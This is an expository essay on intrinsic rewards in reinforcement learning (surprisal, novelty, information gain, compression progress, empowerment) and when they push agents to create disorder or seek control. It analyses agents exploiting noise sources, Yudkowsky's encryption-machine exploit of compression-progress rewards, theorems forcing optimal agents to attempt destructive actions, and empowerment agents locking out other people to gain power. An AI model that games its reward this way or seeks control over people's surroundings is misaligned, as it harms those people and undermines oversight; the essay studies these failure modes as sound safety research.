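# When novelty-seeking and empowerment objectives push agents to create disorder

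## The rewards in question and what counts as disorder

An intrinsic reward is a reward that an artificial agent computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what came next or how unfamiliar a place looks. Designers add intrinsic rewards to get agents to explore, and this often works. The worry is that an agent rewarded for surprise can earn more by making surprising things happen, and one rewarded for having many options can earn more by taking control of its surroundings. Whether agents actually do this depends a good deal on which reward they are given, and "curiosity" covers several quite different ones.

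Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that links observations to actions) so that the agent collects more total reward over time. The algorithm works the same way however the reward is determined. For example, a designer can award a point for winning a game or compute the reward from the agent's own prediction errors.

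The usual choice is a task reward, which marks success at what the designers want done. The trouble is that success can be rare. Put an agent in a maze, give it one point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, and it will earn zero for every action until it stumbles on the exit by luck. Until then the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built such a maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With an added reward for surprise, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had already found something similar in a nine-room map from the video game *Doom*, where even a perfect player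 needs about 350 steps to reach the goal from the farthest starting room. The plain agent never succeeded, and the curious one got a perfect score in 66% of runs. (They ran each method three times, so 66% means two runs.)

Designers normally just add the two rewards together. As Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it, the sum at each step is

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

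where β is a weight that the designer picks. It can be small: Burda and colleagues used 0.01 when they added curiosity to Atari games with sparse rewards. But a small weight doesn't make the intrinsic reward a minor ingredient. In a maze with one distant goal, it is the only reward the agent gets until it first finds the goal.

### Entropy, mutual information and disorder

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work in defining these rewards. The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. Start with a single event. Its surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so with logarithms to base 2, an event with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, an event with probability one quarter has two bits, and a certain event has none. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might happen:

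H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero.

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by finding out another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X for someone who already knows Y. Suppose a person tosses a coin to set a light switch up or down. If the lamp always follows the switch, the lamp's state has one bit of entropy, knowing the switch removes all of it, and the mutual information is one bit. If the lamp instead flickers on and off at random whatever the person does, its entropy is still one bit, but the mutual information is zero. If the lamp follows the switch nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. All three lamps are equally unpredictable to a bystander who can't see the switch, and they differ only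 in how much control the person at the switch has.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes entropy as the disorder of a random variable. "Disorder" here has that sense and means unpredictability, which is not quite the everyday meaning. The shards of a smashed vase look disordered, but while they lie still on the floor they are perfectly predictable from one moment to the next. An agent could therefore wreck a room without making it unpredictable for long, or make it permanently unpredictable without breaking anything. Breakage that the task did not call for is better described as a side effect, and claims about it need separate evidence.

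Unpredictability comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced by learning. An agent that has never pulled a certain lever doesn't know what it does, but a few pulls will settle the matter. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible noise, as when an agent that has watched a million fair coin tosses is no better at predicting the next one. The two are hard to separate in practice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that predictions also fail when the model is too limited to represent the pattern, lacks information it needs, or was trained badly. An agent that goes only by the size of its errors can't distinguish these cases from true randomness, so a pattern too hard for it to learn will affect it much as a coin toss does.

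### Five kinds of intrinsic reward

*Prediction-error curiosity* pays the agent for being wrong about what happens next. In its basic form the reward is simply the surprisal of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and the action a:

reward = −log p(o′ | o, a)

Most designers use the squared distance between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent then observed as the reward. They hope this error is large where the agent has little experience and shrinks as it learns, which would push the agent to explore somewhere new.

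A *novelty reward* pays for observations unlike those the agent has met before. If n(s) counts the agent's visits to a state s, a common version is

reward = 1/√n(s)

Novelty and surprise can occur separately. An unvisited corridor may look just as the agent predicted, and a familiar slot machine may surprise it on every pull. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) observes that they share a weakness, because noisy regions of an environment reliably supply both. For example, nearly every frame of television static is a picture the agent has never seen.

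*Information gain* pays for changes in the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. If θ stands for the unknown workings of the environment and D for the new data, then

information gain = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs after seeing the data have moved from its beliefs before. If they haven't moved, the reward is zero, however improbable the observation was. Information gain is hard to compute for large neural networks. *Learning progress* is a more practical stand-in:

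reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of the world. He had earlier proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, but by 1991 he saw that in a partly random environment the agent would keep returning to whatever is inherently unpredictable, though its model would never improve there. He instead proposed rewarding the agent for improving its model. In a small artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the resulting agent reduced its model's error on the regular part up to ten times faster than random search did.

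The last of the five is *empowerment*, and it is a different sort of thing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, started from the observation that animals, people and players of board games tend to do better when they have more options. In the game Othello, for instance, a player with more available moves is usually better off. They turned this into a number: the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the sensor readings S′ that follow,

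empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

in bits. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could bring about, whether or not it ever does. It also counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire but never senses the result; a surgeon might call that control, but it adds nothing to the person's empowerment.

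Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, illustrate the appeal with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They also make clear that empowerment doesn't reward exploration. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but already has plenty of influence over them has nothing to gain, by this measure, from learning more. Ten years later, Aubret and colleagues knew of no successful use of empowerment for exploration in complex environments. Researchers have had more success with a related objective, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes under skill discovery. In this approach, the agent learns a set of behaviours whose results are easy to tell apart.

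Prediction error, novelty, information gain and learning progress all concern what the agent has seen or knows, while empowerment concerns what it can do. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes Oudeyer and Kaplan's psychological version of this split, between "knowledge-based" and "competence-based" motivation. The labels are only a rough guide. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts the field into curiosity, entropy and competency, and adds that some algorithms combine several of these.

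### Watching noise, making noise and taking control

The best-known objection to prediction-error curiosity is the noisy-TV problem, a thought experiment in which an agent explores a maze containing a television that shows static. Watching never makes the next frame predictable, so the prediction error stays high, and an agent that maximises it should stay in front of the screen forever. Burda and colleagues give the similar example of a coin flip, and Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent transfixed by leaves moving in a breeze. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) pairs the static with a dark room. The static is entirely unpredictable and the dark room entirely predictable, but both are boring because there is nothing left to learn from either.

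The television story has two versions. In one, the television is already on, and the agent wastes its time watching. In the other, the agent holds the remote and the picture changes at random only when it presses a button, so the agent changes its surroundings. Hou and colleagues call these state noise and action-triggered noise. Burda and colleagues put the action-triggered kind of television in their maze. The difference is easy to miss because both versions go by the same name.

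It helps, then, to keep three behaviours apart:

- **Being drawn to noise that already exists.** The agent gets nothing done, but the room is exactly as unpredictable as it was before the agent arrived.
- **Making noise.** The agent acts so that unpredictable things happen which would not have happened otherwise.
- **Gaining control.** The agent acts so that more of what happens next depends on its own choices. When it picks actions because they widen what it can later bring about, the usual name is power-seeking.

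The subject here is agents that make noise or gain control. Being drawn to existing noise, as in the noisy TV example, is instead a failure of attention. The example doesn't prove that curious agents create chaos or grab power, though writers often cite it as if it did. It is partly relevant to making noise, because an agent rewarded for seeing static on a screen will also be rewarded for static it switches on. But it doesn't show whether a trained agent finds the switch, keeps using it, and neglects its task to do so.

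A remedy for randomness in the environment may not work for randomness that the agent causes. Pathak and colleagues had their agent predict only the features of the scene that help identify the action it had just taken. Leaves in a breeze carry no such information, so training does not push the agent's model to represent them, and they stop generating reward. Aubret and colleagues note that this method remains sensitive to randomness that an action produces, so an agent may stop watching the television but still be drawn to the remote.

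Gaining control is also not the same as adding noise. An agent that decides where everything goes will find its surroundings fairly predictable, though people in the room may not, because they don't know its plans.

A simple room with a button and a lever contains both possibilities. Each press of the button shows one of four equally likely pictures on a screen, and the agent can't influence which one appears. The lever has four settings, each of which always moves a box to a different place. If the agent leaves both devices alone, the screen stays blank and the box stays put. The agent chooses the box's positions but not the pictures, though someone who watched only the screen and the box might see both changing in no particular order and conclude that the agent was making the same sort of mess with each. At first, both devices are unfamiliar, and an agent with any of the four knowledge-type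 rewards can earn something by trying either. Once it has learned all there is to learn about them, what it does next depends on which reward it has.

Mathematical analysis can show what a perfect maximiser of each reward would do, but not that a trained agent, with a limited model and finite practice, would come close to it. Experiments in games and mazes can show what trained agents do, but in many of them a researcher added the source of noise on purpose, so they are better evidence that an agent will exploit an existing source than that it will build one. Tests of modified rewards, which discount noise or reward predictability instead, help to show whether the original reward caused the behaviour. Studying damage requires environments with objects that can break or get stuck, while studying control requires agents that maximise empowerment, preferably alongside someone else whose options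 might shrink. Evidence from language models and open-ended agents (agents meant to keep producing new goals, skills or artefacts without a fixed end point) comes from systems closer to the ones people worry about, but there is much less of it, and it rarely isolates an intrinsic reward as the cause.

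## Theory: what an agent that seeks surprise or knowledge would do

A curious agent rewarded for its prediction errors can, in a deterministic world, learn until those errors fall to zero, as its designers hope. When outcomes are random, part of the reward remains however much the agent learns, and simple algebra gives the size of that part.

### The reward that learning can't remove

Let P stand for the true probabilities of the next observation, given the current one and the agent's action, and let q stand for the probabilities that the agent's model assigns. The agent receives the surprisal −log₂ q(o′), and the observation o′ turns up with probability P(o′), so on average the agent receives

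expected reward = −Σ P(o′) log₂ q(o′) = H(P) + KL( P ‖ q )

The KL term measures how far the model is from the truth. Learning shrinks it, and for a perfect predictor it is zero. H(P) is the entropy of the transition itself and doesn't depend on the model. So a perfect predictor still earns an expected reward equal to the entropy of each transition, and it earns more from actions with more random results. If it plans ahead, it maximises the total entropy along its path and will accept some predictable steps to reach a noisier place. Squared error leads to much the same conclusion, because the best prediction is then the average outcome, and its expected squared error is the variance.

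The agent can't get this reward by behaving erratically. If it sets the lever at random, a bystander will find the box hard to predict, but the agent can predict where the box will go because its model takes the chosen setting as an input. The randomness has to come from something other than the agent's own choices. The button is one such source. Each press produces one of four equally likely pictures and so gives a reward of 2 bits.

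Surprisal also sets no natural limit on how much noise the agent seeks. A button that showed one of sixteen pictures at random would give a reward of 4 bits. A camera with 84 by 84 pixels and 256 shades of grey, pointed at perfect static, would give 56,448 bits a frame. An agent that could replace its 2-bit button with a television showing static would receive about 28,000 times as much reward per step, which is the simplest argument that surprisal rewards making noise as well as watching it.

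A deterministic source can also keep surprising an agent. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program computes all of them. If a device displayed the digits one at a time, such a learner would receive about 3.3 bits of surprise reward per digit for as long as the device ran, while a predictor that had worked out the program would receive none.

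### The button under two rewards

Now suppose the agent starts with no idea how often each picture comes up, and treats every possible set of four frequencies as equally likely. On the first press it gives each picture a probability of one quarter, so its surprisal is 2 bits. Its expected information gain is only 0.44 bits. The remaining 1.56 bits are noise, or more exactly the average amount of noise the agent expects from a button it hasn't tried. If the pictures then come up about equally often, the rewards develop like this:

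| Presses so far | Surprisal from the next press | Expected information gain from the next press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 100 | 2 bits | 0.021 bits |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.0022 bits |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | 0.0002 bits |

After a thousand presses, the agent has collected about 2,000 bits of surprisal, while its beliefs about the button have changed by roughly 10 bits in total. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) analyzes a similar case with two possible outcomes, where the expected information gain from the next trial also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

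Under either reward, the lever pays nothing once the agent knows where each setting sends the box.

The information gain from the button never quite reaches zero, however. In a room with nothing else left to learn, an agent that cared only about information gain would keep pressing the button for its 0.0002 bits, because the lever gives exactly zero. But almost any unexplored corridor, or any task reward of ordinary size, will outweigh the gain from a button that the agent has pressed a thousand times. Under surprisal, the corridor always has to compete with 2 bits a press.

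### Knowledge-seeking agents

The most careful work on these rewards concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, so it needs no teacher to hand out rewards and tries to explore its whole world optimally.

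Such an agent predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses. If w_ν is the weight on hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability that ν gives to the next percept e (whatever the agent's sensors deliver), the mixture is

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

As *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes, the mixture keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart: the reducible kind shows up in the weights w_ν, and irreducible noise in ν(e). Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, sets out three agents that differ only in what they receive for a percept:

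| Agent | Reward for percept e | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e)² |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) | the entropy of ξ |
| Kullback–Leibler | entropy of the weights before e, minus their entropy after e | Σ w_ν KL( ν ‖ ξ ) |

The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is information gain in a slightly different form. A single surprising percept can leave the agent less certain than before, which makes the drop in entropy negative, but on average the drop equals the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old. Each agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value, which is the expected sum of its future rewards u, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

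V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ u(eₜ) ]

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the values over a fixed lifetime of m steps, which makes the comparison between the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents very clean. Write x for a whole sequence of m percepts. At the start of the agent's life the two values are

V_Shannon = −Σ ξ(x) log₂ ξ(x)

V_KL = Σ w_ν Σ ν(x) log₂ [ ν(x) / ξ(x) ]

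Subtracting V_KL from V_Shannon leaves Σ w_ν H(ν), the amount of noise the agent expects to encounter. If every hypothesis is deterministic, this term is zero and the two agents have the same preferences, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also observes. In a noisy world, the Shannon agent is rewarded for the noise, unlike the Kullback–Leibler agent.

The Square agent also prefers noise, but its reward can't rise above zero. It gets −0.25 per press of the button on average, compared with −1 for a lever it has mastered. A machine with a million equally likely outcomes would raise its reward only to just below zero, whereas switching from the button to that machine would raise the Shannon agent's reward from 2 bits to about 20. Both agents would press the button, but only the Shannon agent has much reason to look for a noisier one.

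Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the Kullback–Leibler agent doesn't treat noise as information. They also proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Presumably it does so because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

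Aslanides built small working versions of all three agents that run in a web browser. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", he put a noise source next to the agent's starting position in a 10-by-10 maze. The source produced percepts at random from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to meet by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it and explored the maze normally.

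Aslanides designed that maze to trap them, but he also ran a fairer test in a maze whose only randomness was a dispenser that gave task reward 75% of the time. He ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded how much of the maze it visited. When the agents used a model with separate beliefs about each tile, the Kullback–Leibler agent covered 98.8% of the maze on average, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. Some of the Shannon agent's deficit may come from the planning software, which works poorly when the reward has no upper limit.

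With a simpler model, in which only the dispenser's location was unknown, the gap was smaller (77.2% against about 66% for each of the others) and the results varied widely from run to run. The agents differed more clearly in what they did after finding the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents stayed on its tile for good, since it was the only thing in the maze they couldn't predict. The Kullback–Leibler agent had learned everything its model allowed, so no action had any value to it and it wandered at random. The Square and Shannon agents also collected more task reward than an agent that was trying to maximise it. The noise and the reward happened to come from the same tile, but Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward-maximiser's poor performance and didn't entirely rule out a bug.

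These demonstrations confirm what the formulas predict, but only for noise already in the environment, because none of the agents could build or enlarge a noise source.

### Compression progress and the encryption objection

A better measure of learning than surprisal may still have a bad optimum. The best-known argument for this concerns Schmidhuber's proposal to reward compression progress.

His agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. A law of nature is such a description. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, and it saves a great many bits in any record of falling apples. If C is the number of bits that a compressor needs for the agent's history, then

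reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Both compressors must compress the same history, so the agent gets no reward for switching to easier data. It also gets no reward for static.

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in 2009. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI who was in the audience, Schmidhuber offered it as the only goal an AI would need, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied in the question period that the agent could build a machine that would satisfy this goal far better than science or art would. The machine would encrypt long, regular streams of zeros or ones under a secret key, show the agent the result, and then reveal the key.

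Suppose the machine encrypts 1,000 zeros with a random 128-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like 1,000 coin tosses, so the agent's compressor can't shorten it and has to store all 1,000 bits. Then the machine reveals the key. The compressor can now replace the stream with the key and a short instruction to encrypt zeros with it, which together take perhaps 130 bits. The agent has made about 870 bits of progress. (If the revealed key counts as part of the history, both descriptions have to include it and the saving is closer to 1,000 bits.) In the first round the agent may also have to store a description of the cipher, but it can reuse that description in later rounds.

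The machine then picks a new key and starts again. Longer streams yield more progress, since the key stays at 128 bits. Schmidhuber compares 100,000 bits a second to what a film at reasonable resolution requires. An agent that took in encrypted zeros at that rate, with a new key every second, would make almost 100,000 bits of progress every second for as long as the machine ran. Physics would yield less, because the agent can discover a law such as gravity only once.

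The trick works only if the agent has limited computing power. An ideal compressor would have found the short description as soon as it saw the encrypted stream, by trying every key if necessary, and so would gain nothing when the key arrived. But no real machine could feasibly try 2¹²⁸ keys, and Schmidhuber meant his reward for observers with limited computing power. I therefore think the objection is a strong one against any practical version of the proposal.

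Schmidhuber's written account, which predates the exchange, contains a partial defence. He presents the reward as an aid for agents that rarely receive task reward, to be combined with that reward, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm and "kill the cat". An agent that also had a task would have some reason to leave the encryption machine alone, though the strength of that reason would depend on how the two rewards were weighted. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, accepts the general idea but adds caveats, crediting Rayhawk with the point that not everything an agent can compress is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a way to judge in advance which data will allow progress later. An encrypted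 stream whose key is due in a minute would seem very interesting by that measure.

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that the fault lies in the agent rather than the objective. The agent is part of the world it is trying to compress, and it built the machine itself, so an agent with a decent model of its own actions should not count the result as a discovery. This reply would hold if the agent had chosen the key, but in Yudkowsky's example the machine draws the key at random and keeps it hidden. Even an agent that understood the machine perfectly could not compress the stream until the key arrived, so it would still collect its 870 bits as planned. To prevent this, a designer would have to change the objective so that it does not reward progress the agent arranged or foresaw.

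Information gain works better here. The key is the only thing the agent doesn't know, so the reward for each round is at most 128 bits, however long the stream is. The reward is zero if the agent treats each new key as a chance event, like a coin toss, rather than as a lasting fact about its environment.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what would increase compression the most, and he didn't deny that an agent could increase it by doing science. The disagreement matters only to the extent that an agent is capable enough to search for the maximum. An agent that found it would create a peculiar kind of disorder, filling its surroundings with apparent noise so that it could compress the noise later.

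### Agents that have to try everything

Exploration can also cause damage when the agent does it purely for the sake of a task. Cohen and colleagues study agents that maximise an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 and meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available:

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

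Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V* is the value of the best policy from that point on, and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy. The standard is weak in one respect: an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum for ever. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would bring the event about with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem states that for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

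The proof relies on a hypothetical reward that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent tries any plan, such as pressing a red button on the wall, five times and then gives it up for good. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until a sixth press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience can't distinguish the two. In the hypothetical environment, an agent that never presses again falls short of the best value by a fixed amount every time it passes the button, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. Because the agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it must press a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on without end.

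If each attempt at some plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea or entirely ruled it out, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed", and call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach any such event. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself. But the theorem covers every event, so it applies equally to smashing a vase or flooding a building. In these cases, the alternative outcome, where the agent can no longer reach the event, is sometimes harmless, such as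 when somebody locks the vase away. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent might take.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a somewhat weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. Together, the two theorems cover the three best-known agents of this type, two of which, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain. So seeking information gain protects an agent from the noisy television but doesn't make its exploration safe. The pure Kullback–Leibler agent avoids inescapable traps, but BayesExp and Inq must also approach the best possible reward in every environment, which forces them to try everything.

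The theorem doesn't cover agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI. Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a similar agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns an even chance to that time never coming. At the start, testing the second action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it assigns a probability of about 99% to the action never giving a reward. Another test then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent always takes the first action after that.

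### Letting a mentor do the exploring

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which still uses information gain but leaves the choice of exploratory actions to a mentor, who might be a human. Most of the time, Mentee picks the action that looks best for its reward. Occasionally, it hands control to the mentor and watches. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's habits.

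They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to its mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The probability falls because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount from the mentor, it would keep handing over and would eventually gain more information than there was to gain.

They tested this in a 10-by-10 maze with traps and with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, a Thompson sampling agent (which acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true), and the mentor. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The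 other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

The authors point out that the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, and only if the mentor is safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it can still end up in disaster if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

No computer can run these ideal agents exactly. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy for the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents. The program's answers eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when they have. Aslanides's versions looked six steps ahead in a tiny maze. Trained neural networks differ from both the ideal agents and these approximations, and some of the results apply to them better than others.

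Of these arguments, the entropy argument applies best to real agents, because it needs neither unlimited computing power nor a perfect policy. A random transition will still produce surprise after a model has learned it as well as possible. We can't tell from this argument whether training will lead the agent to the noise, since an agent that never happens to press the button will never learn that pressing it is rewarded.

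The Kullback–Leibler agent's indifference to noise is more fragile because it depends on exact Bayesian updating over a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. A neural network has neither. Random data can change a network's parameters, and a reward based on those changes may reward the agent for observing noise. Schmidhuber reports, however, that noise in his 1991 system produced wildly varying errors but hardly changed the predictor in the long run. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning-progress algorithms are this robust to noise in larger environments.

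Only an agent that could invent or operate a cipher could use the encryption machine, which rules out the small networks in most curiosity experiments. The example is a reason not to make compression progress the only goal of a very capable optimiser, but it doesn't show how often a weaker agent would do something similar.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because none is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Designers can also stop training or reduce exploration. The theorem matters in practice because much of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption holds in a video game that restarts when the player dies, but an exploration method that works well there may depend on the restart.

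## Theory: what an agent that seeks control would do

Once an agent that maximises surprisal has learned everything it can, it still earns the entropy left in each outcome after it has chosen its action. Empowerment subtracts exactly that quantity. With A for the agent's actions and S′ for the sensor readings that follow, its formula expands to

empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′|A) ]

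Communications engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can reliably get through a noisy line per use. Here the agent's action is the message, the environment is the line, and the agent's later sensor reading is what arrives at the other end.

The first term is large when many different outcomes are possible, and the second is large when the outcome is uncertain even when the action is known. An agent therefore needs varied outcomes that follow from its own choices. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the two terms diversity and uncertainty, and applies them to an agent's store of knowledge instead of its surroundings. In one example, a program that can produce any melody scores well on diversity, but if every small adjustment changes the tune wildly, the agent has little control over the result.

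### Empowerment in bits

In the room with the button and the lever, the agent now has four ways to operate each device. It can move the lever to any of four settings or press the button with any of four fingers. The pictures come up at random whichever finger it uses. The room also has a worn lever, which sends the box to the right place 70% of the time and to each of the three wrong places 10% of the time. The numbers below are for an agent that picks each of its four options equally often, which is the best it can do with any of these devices.

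| Device | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy given the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random button | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Reliable lever | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Worn lever | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Lever stuck in one place | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For the worn lever, the entropy given the action is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.36 bits. A 30% failure rate therefore removes more than two thirds of the agent's control. A surprisal-maximiser would pick the button, which provides no empowerment.

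An agent can score zero on empowerment in two ways. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the first, in which every action leads to the same next state, as with the stuck lever. In the second, as with the button, many things happen but none of them depend on the agent's actions.

An agent can usually leave a button alone, in which case it controls whether the screen is blank or shows a picture, and that choice is worth 1 bit. The choice is still worth only 1 bit if the button can show any of sixteen pictures, or if it turns on a television full of static. An agent that seeks empowerment might therefore want to be able to turn a noisy television on and off, but it has no reason to want the television to be noisier.

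Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. They usually count the results of several actions in a row. In a 10-by-10 maze where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but many end in the same square. The agent can reach about 11 squares from the worst positions (3.46 bits) and about 46 from the best (5.52 bits), so an agent maximizing empowerment would prefer open junctions to dead ends.

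This also limits the reward. If the agent looks far enough ahead to reach all 100 squares from anywhere, every position is worth log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent finds nothing worth choosing. In practice the limit may not be very reassuring, since an agent could raise it by getting new tools or better sensors.

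### When control requires disorder

An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to remove noise that interferes with its actions. Repairing the worn lever would raise the agent's empowerment from 0.64 bits to 2 bits. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) found the same pattern in a small, simulated ring-shaped world, where the agent's empowerment fell as noise increased and rose when it had a skill that made its movements less prone to slip.

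But the agent will accept noise if it gets enough control in return. Suppose it must choose between a lever with two settings that always works and a lever with four settings that works 85% of the time and goes to each of the three wrong settings 5% of the time. The reliable lever gives 1 bit of control. The faulty one gives 2 bits minus about 0.85 bits lost to noise, or 1.15 bits, so the agent chooses it, and its surroundings become less predictable even to the agent. Physical damage can also increase control. An agent that knocks a hole in a wall can reach the next room, and the rubble doesn't matter unless it gets in the way.

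The agent's behavior depends heavily on what it can sense. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that if the empowerment calculation includes only location sensors, the agent cares only about its influence over where it will be. Such an agent would have no reason to break a vase or to avoid breaking it, unless the vase or its pieces blocked the way.

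Other people are a more worrying case. Suppose the lever works perfectly, but 30% of the time somebody else comes in afterwards and moves the box to one of the other three places. If the agent can't foresee when this will happen, its empowerment is 0.64 bits, the same as with the worn lever, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person's deliberate actions from a mechanical fault. Locking the door restores the full 2 bits and makes the room more orderly, but it does so by taking away the other person's influence over the room.

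So empowerment pushes an agent towards control, and towards disorder only where control requires it. Surprisal does almost the reverse, since it rewards disorder directly and rewards control only if that helps to produce more disorder.

### Control as an end and as a means

An agent that isn't rewarded for control can still seek it as a means to another goal. The two motives often lead to the same behaviour, but once the agent has enough control to reach that goal, only a reward for control gives it a reason to seek more.

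If an agent's only task is to keep the box in the third place, a lever stuck on the third setting suits it perfectly. The agent would give up the other three settings for anything that made the third more secure. By contrast, an empowerment-maximiser would place no value on the stuck lever and would want all four settings, even though it had no use for any of them.

An agent that seeks power as a means to another goal will give up power to reach that goal, and may stop acquiring more when doing so would hinder the goal more than help it. If power is itself the goal, the agent has no reason to stop before it reaches the limit set by its sensors and actions.

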